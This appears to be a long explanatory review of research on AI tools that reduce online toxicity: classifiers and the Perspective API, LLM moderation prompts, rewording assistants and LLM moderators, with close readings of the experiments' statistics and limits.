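# Using AI moderators to reduce conflict and toxicity on social media: evidence and limits

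## What AI moderators do and how their effects are measured

AI moderation uses software, and lately large language models, to keep arguments on social media, forums and comment pages from turning abusive. A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text that can read a conversation and write a reply to it. Automated moderation is older than these models. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026), almost all major platforms now use classifiers, programs that sort comments into categories, as the first line of moderation, while people mostly review edge cases and appeals and label training data. Unlike classifiers, LLMs can also propose gentler wording, answer an insult, or explain a rule to the person who broke it.

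In an invented quarrel on a town's online forum, Dana, who runs a bakery, writes that closing the high street to cars will ruin her. Marek, who moved to the town from Poland, calls her a greedy idiot. Dana starts typing that people like him wreck every place they move to and that he should go back where he came from. A neighbour, Ines, politely adds that foreigners should not get a vote on the closure.

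While Dana is still typing, software can warn her or suggest a rewording. For example, a plug-in for the forum program Discourse simply asks writers whether they are sure when a draft looks toxic. In the thread, an AI moderator can post a comment to keep the discussion civil, or an AI mediator can try to help Dana and Marek understand each other without punishing either. If Dana posts her comment, a bot can reply publicly and ask her to reconsider, which researchers call counterspeech. A model can also check the comment against the forum's rules and remove it or pass it to a human. Afterwards, a chatbot can message Dana privately. The platform can also leave the comment up but reorder what other people see, so that fewer of them come across it.

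These interventions affect different people. If Dana accepts a rewording, the insult never reaches Marek. Removing her comment spares later readers, though Dana may learn only that she got caught. A private conversation comes too late to help Marek and aims only to change Dana's next comment. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) contrast this rehabilitative approach with punitive ones such as bans. Reordering the feed does nothing to Dana, and she may never know it happened.

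### From scoring a comment to answering it

An older classifier can do only some of these jobs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how engineers build one. They collect thousands of examples, label each as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and train the classifier to distinguish the two. The classifier has to infer the rule from the examples, without access to the policy's text. It returns a label or a number for Dana's comment. If the forum changes its rules, someone has to retrain it.

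A language model receives the rules together with the comment, in a text called a prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical prompt, which joins a task instruction, the policy and the content. Its example also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model returns a verdict, an estimated probability that the content breaks the policy, and a written rationale. A forum owner can change a rule by editing a sentence in the prompt, and can also add sample comments that do and do not break the rules. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) compares prompts with and without such samples.

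The same model becomes a conversational moderator when the prompt asks for a reply instead of a verdict. Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, wrote three such prompts for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from that year. One only told it to respond as a moderator. Another told it to use nonviolent communication, which stresses listening and empathy, and the third told it to ask Socratic questions that lead people to examine their own beliefs. To refine the prompts, the researchers had the model play both the moderator and the offending user for three turns each, read the results, and rewrote the moderator's instructions until it replied as they intended.

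A prompt is less binding than a rulebook, however, even apart from the model's outright errors of judgement. *Case as Judge* (2026) points out that minor changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions about identical content. Neumann and colleagues add that the instructions of the company that built the model take priority over the forum's prompt, so even an apparently hard rule can be overridden by instructions the forum does not control. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy-reading model takes too much time and computing power to run easily over everything on a platform, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. Internally, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the slower model examines.

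### Toxicity, hate speech and incivility

"Toxicity" is the broadest term for what has gone wrong in Dana's thread. Most researchers borrow their definition from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, which describes a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave a discussion (Perspective API, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). Ordinary usage is looser. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked online workers what they look for in a "toxic" comment. About one in ten mentioned comments that were unconstructive or off-topic, an answer nobody gave for "hateful" comments.

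The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. This is a working definition, and international human rights law has no universal one.

Incivility is a matter of tone. Rossini's practical test in *Beyond Incivility* is whether one could delete the uncivil feature, such as a vulgar word or name-calling, without changing the comment's substance. Rossini distinguishes incivility from intolerance, which lies in the substance itself and includes hate speech.

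Marek's "greedy idiot" is therefore uncivil and probably toxic, but it isn't hate speech, because he attacks Dana for greed and not for her identity. Dana's reply is all three. Ines's comment contains no rude words, but she wants to take a right away from people because of where they come from. Rossini counts a similar claim, that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, as intolerance. A filter for rudeness would catch Marek's comment and miss Ines's, although on Rossini's account hers is the greater threat to democratic discussion.

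Such cases are not rare. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) labelled tone and content separately in 2,030 memes from a research collection of hateful and harmless memes. They judged 31% to be both uncivil and intolerant, 13% uncivil but tolerant, and 6% civil but intolerant. The proportions on a real platform will differ, because the collection was built to test software. Still, an AI moderator that taught Dana to write like Ines would reduce the incivility in the thread but not the intolerance.

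### The Perspective score and the 0.7 threshold

Much of the research on online hostility measures toxicity with the Perspective API, a free Jigsaw service that has run since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. A researcher sends the API a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, with separate scores on request for attributes such as insults, threats and profanity.

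Users of Perspective commonly read its score as the share of people who would find a comment toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes 0.7 to mean seven people in ten. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) repeats an example from the service's documentation in which "You are an idiot" scores 0.8, or eight people in ten. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. The score therefore expresses the model's confidence under that artificial split. A survey of 17,280 people by Kumar and colleagues supports this objection, as only half of the participants agreed that content was toxic when Perspective rated it 90% likely to be.

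The researcher chooses the threshold of 0.7, and every comment that scores at or above it counts as toxic. In a pilot by Kumar and colleagues with 800 comments, raters generally judged comments below 0.7 not toxic and those above it toxic. But agreement was only about 65% for scores between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 90% for scores below 0.1. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) used human labels to set a threshold of 0.531 instead, and its rule still misjudged 18% of the test tweets. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also produces more false positives, which are acceptable comments wrongly judged to break the rules. The threshold can also create an apparent effect in an experiment. If a rewording tool lowers a comment's score from 0.72 to 0.68, the count of toxic comments falls by one, though hardly any reader would notice the difference.

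Perspective also scores each text in isolation, and only its first 501 characters. If a neighbour quotes Dana's "go back where you came from" to condemn it, the offending words are still there, and Hartmann and colleagues list such counterspeech among the things the tool mistakes for hate. They also report that it flags reclaimed slurs, which are insults a group has taken over for its own use, too often and tends to miss implicit hate, as in Ines's case. Discourse warns forum owners that friendly swearing, such as "I love you man" with an expletive in the middle, sets off the standard model. The tool can also miss irony, since "what a generous neighbour you are" contains nothing rude. Scores vary by language too. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

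Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without numbering the versions, so scores from different dates are not strictly comparable. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which rescoring the same standard set of texts cut the number labelled toxic by 49%.

Google is closing Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and reduced demand for this kind of standalone tool. Hartmann's team has published scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but from January 2027 nobody will be able to score new comments with Perspective, so anyone repeating an older experiment will need a different measure.

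### Random assignment, confidence intervals and null results

Suppose Dana's forum wants to know whether private chatbot conversations work. 400 users who posted a toxic comment last month agree to take part. A computer randomly assigns 200 of them to talk to the chatbot and the other 200 to a control group that does not. This is a field experiment, a randomized test on people using a real platform as they normally would. Over the following month, 50 people in the chatbot group (25%) and 60 in the control group (30%) post another toxic comment.

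Most of the drop in the share of offenders, from 100% to 25%, would have happened without the chatbot, because people enter such a study just after their worst moment and many cool off by themselves. The forum needs a control group to separate this drop from the chatbot's effect. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in temper, age, politics and everything else, so the five-point gap between them is the best estimate of what the chatbot did. Consent has to come before assignment, or the forum would be comparing willing people with unwilling ones. Foote and colleagues therefore drew their control group from users who had also consented but then had no conversation.

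The five-point reduction could still be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the experiment, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. Here it runs from a 13.7-point reduction to a 3.7-point increase in the share of people who offend again. Because the range includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant, which is called a null result. The data are consistent with both a sizeable benefit and a slight harm, so they don't prove that the chatbot has no effect. With 2,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to a reduction of between 2.2 and 7.8 points, and the result would be statistically significant. An interval from a one-point reduction to a one-point increase would also be a null result, but a much more informative one, because it would rule out any large effect.

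### Four kinds of outcome

What the forum chooses to measure matters just as much. Ratings by outside readers are the weakest evidence. People outside the quarrel, or a classifier used in their place, compare Dana's draft with the model's rewording and judge which is more respectful. Good ratings show that the model can write politely, but not whether Dana would accept the wording or whether Marek would calm down on reading it.

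Participants' own reports are more valuable because they come from people who have been moderated. Cho and colleagues asked participants to score, from 0 to 4, how far the moderator had made them more cooperative and respectful, and how fair and specific it had been. The participants were paid workers playing Reddit users. The researchers also had observers rate the conversations, since a moderated person and a bystander may see the same exchange differently. Surveys of this kind record how participants felt, or at least what they were willing to tell a researcher a few minutes later.

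Behaviour in a session is harder to fake. Researchers can count whether a participant took the moderator's suggested wording and whether their next three comments contained insults. But sessions are short, participants usually know they are being studied, and the moderator is still present.

Behaviour on the platform weeks later is the most important measure, because it is what the forum wanted to change, but it is also the hardest to get. Researchers need access to accounts and often to moderators' logs. They also need a large sample to detect a modest effect, because over two-thirds of the Reddit accounts that post extremely toxic comments do so only occasionally, as Foote and colleagues note. Even with enough data, a fall in Dana's toxic comments is hard to interpret, because she may have mellowed, started posting less, or opened a second account.

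The main reason for this effort is the intention-behaviour gap, the difference between what people say they will do and what they then do. Dana may sincerely tell a chatbot on Tuesday that she is ashamed and will think before she types, but still lash out on Friday night when somebody else calls her an idiot. Foote and colleagues stress that toxic posting often depends on the situation, including how other people in the conversation behave and whether the platform allows anonymity, and a resolution made in a calm private chat changes neither. They also observe that nearly all earlier research on persuasive chatbots relied on paid participants who reported their own attitudes, a design that cannot detect the gap.

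## Writing help before a comment is posted

Before language models could suggest gentler wording, platforms such as Instagram, YouTube and TikTok asked people to think again before posting. Twitter (now X) tested a similar request in a field experiment large enough to detect small effects.

### Twitter's request to reconsider

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes the experiment, which ran for six weeks from February 2021. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time. A classifier checked each English-language reply to another user for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. If a reply scored above a threshold, people in the treatment group saw their draft again and could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. People in the control group posted without interruption. Before the launch, human annotators had judged 95% of a sample of flagged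 replies to be toxic, which suggests that few prompts were false alarms.

The software randomly assigned people to a prompted group or a control group when they first wrote a reply of this kind, so all 219,052 were ordinary users who had been about to post something offensive. Over the six weeks, the control group sent an average of 6.20 offensive replies each and the prompted group 5.80, a reduction of 6.4%. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 9%, so the effect was almost certainly real, but small.

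The effect was small because most users didn't withdraw or soften their replies. Out of every 100 prompted replies, users sent 69 unchanged, cancelled 9 and revised 22. The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the original drafts and found 37 less offensive, 60 just as offensive and three more offensive. This means only about 8 prompts in 100 led to a softer reply. Of the 100 revisions, 23 changed nothing of substance and 18 only disguised a swear word with asterisks or similar substitutions.

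The asterisks also create a measurement problem, because the same classifier triggered the prompts and counted the offensive replies afterwards. If a disguised swear word scores below the threshold, part of the 6.4% reduction comes from users changing how they spell swear words.

The prompt had some lasting effect. Compared with the control group, 12.9% fewer prompted users went on to write a fifth offensive draft. Outsiders' replies to prompted users were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9%, compared with 3.1% for the control group). But the prompt became less effective with repetition, as users cancelled 11% of their replies the first time they saw it and fewer each time after that. Habitual offenders reacted to their first prompt about as often as people who triggered it only once, a better result than the researchers had expected.

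The prompts here did not stop people from replying, which is an obvious worry with this approach. Prompted users sent 201 replies on average and control users 199, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from about 1% fewer replies to 4% more, which rules out a large loss of participation.

### GPT-3 as an assistant in arguments about guns

Twitter left its users to find better words themselves. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that supplied them, using GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. The assistant never joined the discussion in its own voice, as a moderator would. The researchers wanted people to feel heard by an opponent, not necessarily to reach agreement.

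In October 2022, 1,574 Americans recruited through a survey firm took part. Each first said whether US gun laws should be stricter, were about right or should be less strict. The researchers' chat platform then paired everyone who wanted stricter laws with someone who did not, for an anonymous text chat. It randomly assigned some pairs to a control group that chatted without help. In each of the other pairs, only one person received the assistant and a short tutorial on using it.

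The software held back that person's first message of more than four words, and GPT-3 produced three alternatives, which appeared in random order. One restated the partner's main point to show that the writer had understood it. Another validated the partner's view by acknowledging, without agreeing, that it was legitimate to hold. The third made the message more polite. The writer could send one of the three, edit any of them, or send the original. The same thing happened at every other turn, and the conversation was meant to end after four interruptions. Both partners then filled in a survey.

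Unlike Twitter's prompt, the assistant offered help even when a draft wasn't offensive. On Dana's forum, it would have offered to improve both Ines's courteous comment about foreigners and Marek's insult, and tried to preserve each writer's position.

Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the process with a diagram. A supporter of gun control writes that guns are a stain on democracy, and the partner answers that guns help protect it. The supporter then drafts "You are incredibly naive." GPT-3 offers a restatement that begins "I understand that you value guns", a polite version that begins "I think maybe you haven't considered this", and a validation that begins "I appreciate that you want to protect democracy". The supporter sends the restatement, and the partner concedes a valid point before disagreeing.

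The example also shows that changing a message's "tone" can change the attitude it expresses. The draft expressed contempt, while the message that was sent expressed an understanding the writer may not have felt. Argyle and colleagues checked whether rewording changed the subject by sorting messages into topics such as background checks and school safety, and found practically the same mixture before and after. This is good evidence that GPT-3 did not steer the debate to other topics, but it cannot show whether people meant what they sent.

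How often participants accepted the help is unclear. Argyle and colleagues report that GPT-3 suggested 2,742 rewordings and that participants accepted 1,798 of them. Of those accepted, 40% were polite versions, 30% restatements and 30% validations. But when they compare the tone of messages before and after rewording, they count only 899 replaced originals, exactly half of 1,798. The software also showed rewordings three at a time, so 2,742 of them would amount to 914 interruptions. The acceptance rate could therefore be a third (899 of 2,742), two-thirds (1,798 of 2,742) or nearly 100% (899 of 914).

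### Four points out of a hundred

The survey measured conversation quality, meaning whether people felt heard, understood and respected by their partner. It also measured "democratic reciprocity", their attitude to opponents in general, with statements such as "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation".

The clearest gains were among the partners, who never saw the assistant. When it intervened at least once, partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in comparable control chats did, and scored 2.5 points higher on reciprocity. When it intervened all four times, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. The people using the assistant did not rate the conversation any better, which is unsurprising, since their partners were still writing without help. But their reciprocity rose by nearly as much as their partners'.

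Press coverage of the experiment often describes the conversations as less divisive. David Wingate, one of the researchers, told BYU News that the more often people used the rewordings, the more likely participants were to feel that the conversation had not been divisive (*AI-powered chat assistance elevates online conversation quality, BYU study finds*). The main results do not include a separate score for divisiveness, and the closest measure is reciprocity.

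Comparisons by number of rewordings are also weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment. The researchers randomized who got the assistant but not how long people stayed, and only 44% of participants were in chats that reached the full length. Argyle and colleagues therefore compared each group with control chats of the same length. This works only if the assistant did not influence who left early. Several tests support that assumption, but if the interruptions drove off the most impatient people, some of the 6-point gain would reflect who remained.

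Ethan Busby, another of the researchers, told *Nautilus* that the gain in quality was comparable to those in other conversation experiments, which *Nautilus* called modest. When the team contacted participants again nearly three months later, it found no remaining effect.

Views on gun policy moved slightly in all the conversations, but no more with the assistant than without it. The researchers count this as a success, because a tool that softened arguments by quietly changing people's opinions would be a propaganda tool. The result also means that rewording is unlikely to settle the dispute itself.

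### Which features of a comment improve the reply

Argyle and colleagues reason that people who feel understood become more willing to listen. Their experiment does not show which part of a reworded message produces the effect, because it pools all three kinds of rewording and compares them with no help. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, tested some of these parts separately.

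In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 3,340 supporters of the main parties in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each person imagined writing a social media post on a political issue that mattered to them, and typed their position and reasons. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument to that position, which the survey presented as a reply from another, fictitious user.

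The researchers varied four features of the counterargument at random:

- **Tone:** it disagreed respectfully, or it used sarcasm and ridicule, with phrases such as "Utter nonsense".
- **Justification:** it cited facts, or it only expressed anger, sadness or frustration that anyone could hold such a view.
- **Compromise:** it invited further discussion, or it declared that common ground was unlikely.
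- **Party:** the writer belonged to the participant's own party, belonged to the opposing party, or mentioned no party.

GPT-4 generated the text for each feature from a separate prompt, so that a polite comment would not also have better evidence. Participants then wrote a reply, and three people coded the replies by hand. A high-quality reply had to give a properly connected reason or show willingness to compromise, and contain no disrespect or attack on a party.

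A respectful tone raised the share of high-quality replies by 9 percentage points, evidence by 6 and openness to compromise by 5. Leaving out the party label added another 4 to 5 points, even when the alternative was a label from the participant's own party. The researchers estimate that all four together raise the share from 24% to 47%. Among the roughly 300 people who happened to receive either all four good features or all the bad ones, the difference was somewhat smaller, 47% against 29%. The estimated doubling depends on all four features, although King's College London's *The key to better online debate* (2025) attributes it to respect and compromise.

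These results support part of the explanation behind the GPT-3 assistant. Tone mattered more than anything else the researchers varied, and participants tended to reply in the same tone, answering disrespect with disrespect. Ridicule also made them think the argument was weaker and its writer less informed, whether the comment contained evidence or only emotion. Politeness could therefore plausibly improve a conversation, because people put more effort into answering someone they take seriously. However, the experiment did not test restatement or validation, which made up 60% of the rewordings that Argyle's participants accepted.

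The experiment also did not include a neutral tone. It compared only explicit courtesy with open mockery, so the 9-point difference could come from courtesy helping, mockery hurting, or both. The distinction hardly matters for a tool that interrupts only offensive drafts, since mockery is what it tries to replace. But for an assistant that also polishes messages that were already civil, the benefit could be much smaller than 9 points.

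Including facts in a comment improved the replies even when the comment was rude, but a tool that only softens language doesn't add facts. Dana might get a better answer from Marek by describing what happened to shop takings in the next town than by adding sympathetic phrases to her complaint. But an assistant that found those figures for her would be helping her to win the argument, and would have to get them right. It would also find it much harder to stay neutral, as Argyle and colleagues wanted.

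As in the gun experiment, better debate did not change positions on the issue. Evidence and respect did make participants more willing to accept that there could be valid reasons for other views. These findings are based on one reply to one comment, so they cannot show whether courtesy would keep a long thread from deteriorating. The effects of compromise and of leaving out the party label were also significantly larger among people who seldom or never use social media, and these people do not write most online comments.

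### When everyone has the assistant

The partners in the gun experiment received no tutorial, so they had less reason than the users to suspect that software had altered the messages. On a platform that gives everyone the same tool, readers would know about it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that situation. The researchers put 680 paid Americans into groups of five on a site resembling Reddit, where each group held three ten-minute discussions, on cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. They randomly assigned each group to work without AI or with one of four tools, all running on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. One tool was a chat assistant in a sidebar, and the others offered ideas for starting a conversation, feedback on a draft, or three ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed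 neutral.

Comments were longer with every AI tool, rising from an average of 19 words without AI to 29 with the chat assistant. The conversation starters spread comments more evenly among the five members of a group. People who used the chat assistant or the ready-made replies became more likely to say that AI suggestions would encourage them to join online discussions.

Readers were less pleased, and all four tools increased the number of "dislike" reactions. Participants found the comments less informative and of lower quality in groups with the chat assistant or the conversation starters. They also gave lower ratings to the replies they received with every tool except the ready-made replies. Many described the AI's text as generic or robotic. Møller and colleagues also report that the quality of conversation declined after AI text entered a thread, even among people who had not used the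 tool.

Participants in the groups with AI tools also suspected more of the others of using AI. They thought that between 38% and 44% had used it, compared with 14% in the groups without AI, where nobody had been given a tool. Some of this increase was justified, because everyone in the groups with tools had received instructions for one and could guess that the others had it too. Users of a real platform could make the same guess. Once they know that a button produces "I appreciate that you want to protect democracy", they may stop reading it as appreciation. None of these experiments tested that directly, but it could explain why the partners in the gun chats liked the assisted messages while Møller's participants often did not.

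The two experiments also had different aims. Møller and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make people more interested and encourage them to comment, and two of the prompts said its text need not be overly respectful. Their results are therefore a warning about AI-assisted writing in general, not evidence that kinder wording annoys people. The tool most like a rewording assistant was the feedback on drafts, which left the writing to the user. In the groups that had it, 43% of participants felt they shared values with the others, compared with 34% without AI. But they rated the replies they received lower than the control group did. They often ignored the advice when little was at stake, and in the discussion of cats and dogs they posted 42% of comments exactly as first drafted.

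As a less obvious side effect of the ready-made replies, participants chose the agreeing version 49% of the time and the disagreeing one only 21%. They chose agreement slightly more often in the political discussion. A thread can become calmer because people disagree more politely or because they disagree less, and a toxicity score can't show which happened.

### Better comments, less engagement

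AI can also help before a person starts writing, by summarizing the discussion so far. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, tested this in two preregistered experiments on simulated social media sites. People who saw an AI-generated summary wrote better comments, and the summaries did not systematically make the comments more toxic or negative. But these people engaged less with the threads. Their comments also became more similar in meaning to the summary, which suggests that it shaped what they thought the discussion was about.

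A likely reason for the lower engagement is that someone who has read a summary of the main arguments for and against closing the high street has less need to read forty comments, and may feel that another would add nothing. That could improve a forum with many repetitive quarrels, but it would be a loss if the people who dropped out had something unusual to say, or if the summary left out a minority's complaint and later comments did the same. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) report a related effect in *Narratives and Perspectives*. In their experiment with 144 people, displaying the percentage of commenters who agreed with a view increased social conformity.

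Whether better comments come at the expense of participation depends on the tool. Twitter's prompt slightly reduced offensive replies and left the total number of replies unchanged, probably because it interrupted only a small fraction of what people wrote. Summaries, which reach everyone who opens a thread, came with better comments but lower engagement. Møller's writing tools led to more text but lower ratings from readers. A platform would need to measure both participation and comment quality to detect these losses.

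*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026), a study from outside the laboratory, links AI writing to more engagement, especially comments. Much of that link seems to come from differences between the people who use AI and those who don't. The coefficient for comments, which measures the strength of the association, falls from 0.95 across all posts to 0.19 when comparing posts by the same author. The association is still positive, so readers do not always turn away from AI-assisted text. But comments can be hostile, so an increase in their number does not show that the discussion is better.

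### What volunteers cannot show about hostile strangers

The gun experiment provides little evidence about people who avoid political conversations, and even less about those who go online looking for a fight, because everyone in it had agreed to take part in a study and then to talk to a stranger. Busby told Nautilus that people avoid political discussions because they dislike disagreement and are unsure how the conversation will go. The magazine also cites a 2019 study in which people expected more money for talking to an ideological opponent than to someone on their own side.

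The setting was also unusually gentle, because each conversation was private, between two anonymous people with no earlier quarrel. Dana is writing in front of her neighbours to a man who has just called her a greedy idiot, and a conciliatory answer might feel to her like a public defeat. Bail, who helped design the assistant, told Duke Today that it "was not designed to pull people back from the brink" once they were already arguing. It was meant to put a conversation on a better course from the start, so results from that use cannot show that it would work in the middle of a feud.

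Participants also couldn't avoid the assistant while they stayed in the chat. It interrupted them on schedule, and they knew that trying it was part of the study. On a forum, Dana could ignore it or switch it off. The Twitter experiment gives a better idea of how people behave when they are angry and haven't been recruited for a study, and only about 8 in 100 of its prompts led to a softer reply. The comparison is imperfect, since Twitter interrupted only offensive drafts and didn't suggest alternative wording. A good suggestion might persuade some of the people who changed nothing, particularly those who regretted their tone but couldn't think of another way to make the point. Current models can also write more naturally than GPT-3 did in 2022, but better wording is of no use to someone who wants to hurt the other person.

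How the reader will react is just as uncertain. The partners in the gun chats had no particular reason to doubt that a kind message was sincere. If Dana suddenly wrote that she understood how much Marek valued a quiet street, he might take it for sarcasm, recognise the software's wording, or be relieved. None of these experiments showed reworded messages to people in a real quarrel and recorded what they wrote next.

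A forum could find out by changing Twitter's design slightly. Whenever the classifier flagged a draft, the software would randomly show the writer either the plain request to reconsider or the same request with a suggested rewording. The forum would need to follow both groups for several weeks, including a period with the tool switched off, and count their insults, their total comments and the replies they received. People should judge a sample of the comments, because the classifier that triggers the requests might miss insults disguised with asterisks.

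## A language model as moderator in a live discussion

An AI moderator replies publicly to someone who has already posted an insult, whereas a rewording tool works on a draft before anyone else sees it. Cho and colleagues presented an experiment with AI moderators at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024, and they describe it as the first known study of language models in this role.

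The researchers began by defining what a good moderator should achieve. Earlier writing on moderation suggested that it should make people more willing to cooperate and more respectful. Research on online communities found that people resist moderation less when they find the rules clear and fair, so the researchers added two requirements for the moderator itself. It has to be fair to everyone in the conversation, and its suggestions have to be specific and relevant. A moderator can meet these two requirements just by writing well, but whether it makes someone more cooperative or respectful depends on how that person reacts.

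### Workers playing angry Reddit users

The researchers wanted realistic conflict without testing an unproven bot on real users. They took 20 arguments from four busy Reddit forums on news, world news, technology and science, each containing a comment that Reddit had marked as controversial. GPT-4 screened the candidates, and the researchers made the final choice by hand and anonymised the threads. A paid worker then read a thread and continued the conversation as the person who had written the controversial comment. The moderator spoke first, and each side had three turns. Nobody else could join in, so that any difference between conversations would come from the moderator's approach rather than from bystanders.

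The workers had instructions to capture the attitude and emotions of the person they were playing and not to be afraid of obscenity. One sample reply swears at the moderator. The workers knew that the moderator could be a bot or a human. They earned $1.50 per conversation, and some said they found it emotionally taxing to act as somebody else.

The prompts drew on conflict resolution, nonviolent communication and cognitive behavioural therapy, the source of the Socratic questions. The Socratic prompt was by far the most detailed. It told GPT-4 to write like a human Reddit user and act as a mediator who acknowledges people's frustration, offers each of them a counterargument, and suggests a specific way to make their original, well-meant point. For comparison, the researchers tested Cosmo-XL, a dialogue model trained to encourage considerate behaviour, both alone and with a second program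 that supplied social rules of thumb.

The moderators responded very differently in a thread about China's social credit system. Cosmo-XL made a clumsy remark about "the asian perspective" and, when the worker called the remark racist, replied that it was simply stating a fact. With the rules of thumb added, Cosmo-XL said that the system's problems were not Angela Merkel's fault, although nobody had mentioned her. The nonviolent version of GPT-4 asked everyone to debate without being condescending, and the worker replied that condescension was in Americans' nature. The Socratic version advised the other user to give examples of how the system infringes human rights. It then asked the offending user to think about how the consequences of a low social credit score differ from those of a low American credit rating.

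### Fair and specific advice, modest effects

The workers who took part and observers who read the finished conversations rated the moderators on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant "so-so". The average scores follow.

| Moderator | Rated by | Specific | Fair | Made user more cooperative | Made user more respectful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Socratic | Participants | 3.24 | 3.30 | 2.62 | 2.46 |
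| | Observers | 3.48 | 3.14 | 1.89 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4, plain | Participants | 2.58 | 2.86 | 2.36 | 2.22 |
| | Observers | 2.63 | 2.71 | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4, nonviolent | Participants | 2.34 | 2.79 | 2.13 | 1.66 |
| | Observers | 2.85 | 2.74 | 1.55 | 1.37 |
| Cosmo-XL | Participants | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| | Observers | 1.25 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.13 |

The Socratic prompt scored highest on every question. Its lead over all the other moderators was statistically significant for specificity and fairness, but not for cooperation and respect, where it scored only a quarter of a point more than the plain prompt. Part of its lead may come from the extra time the researchers spent refining it, rather than from therapy techniques. The nonviolent prompt seems to have added nothing, since participants gave it lower scores than an instruction simply to moderate.

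The middling scores for cooperation and respect may still be too high. The study had no control group that continued the argument without a moderator, so the workers had to estimate how much the moderator had changed them. The sample was also small, with 189 conversations from at most 28 workers.

Observers saw less improvement than the participants reported. Cho and colleagues conclude that outsiders miss some of a moderator's influence because people don't show everything they feel in what they write. They may be right, but other forum users also see only what people write. If Dana privately softens towards Marek but her next comment doesn't show it, he doesn't benefit.

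The researchers defend role-play by citing evidence that it teaches real social skills, along with the Stanford prison experiment and Milgram's obedience experiments, in which artificial situations produced disturbing behaviour. Those precedents suggest that a role can draw people in, but they provide little evidence about whether someone paid to act angry gives way as easily as someone who is angry. The researchers expected workers to be more stubborn when they liked the character they were playing, but these workers reported becoming more cooperative and respectful. Perhaps people prefer to let a sympathetic character behave well, a motive that a real offender, who is not playing a character, would lack.

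### A bot that supplies missing arguments

Changing people's manners is difficult, but a bot may be able to improve a discussion in another way. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) built ArgumentBot for their paper *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*. The bot only mentions points that nobody has raised, and does not comment on anyone's behaviour.

The researchers asked 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society about using AI in healthcare, and compiled a list of arguments from their answers. They then recruited British participants through Prolific to discuss for ten minutes, mostly in groups of five, whether healthcare should use AI. After 2, 5 and 8 minutes, a GPT model compared the conversation with the list, picked a missing argument at random, and posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered", with a short explanation the researchers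 had written in advance. The posts did not include a request to respond.

The first experiment, in July 2024, had 1,786 participants. It compared groups without the bot to groups where it appeared as "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)". The second, in December 2024, had 2,611 participants and added the names "Alex (AI Moderator)" and "Alex (AI Participant)".

The researchers removed the bot's messages, then used GPT-4o to count the different arguments people made. In the first experiment, groups averaged 14.7 arguments without the bot and 16.2 with it. In the second, they averaged 15.4 without the bot, 17.4 (13% more) when it was labelled a moderator, and 16.6 (8% more) when it was labelled an AI moderator. When it appeared as an ordinary participant, its effect on the number of arguments per person was not statistically significant. The moderator's messages were highlighted in orange, so people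 may have responded to the colour as much as to the label.

The count is imperfect, since two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's labels for only 80% of a sample of comments. It is also unclear how many of the extra arguments were people's own ideas. The bot put up to three new arguments into each discussion, and the groups mentioned at most two more than the control groups, so people may have been repeating its arguments. But in one transcript, participants built on a suggestion. Alex mentioned that AI is good at spotting rare symptoms, a participant answered that it could replace nurses in detecting problems, and another then asked about mass unemployment among nurses. In a different group, Alex said that AI was difficult to fit into existing health systems, and the next people to write ignored this and continued their own exchange.

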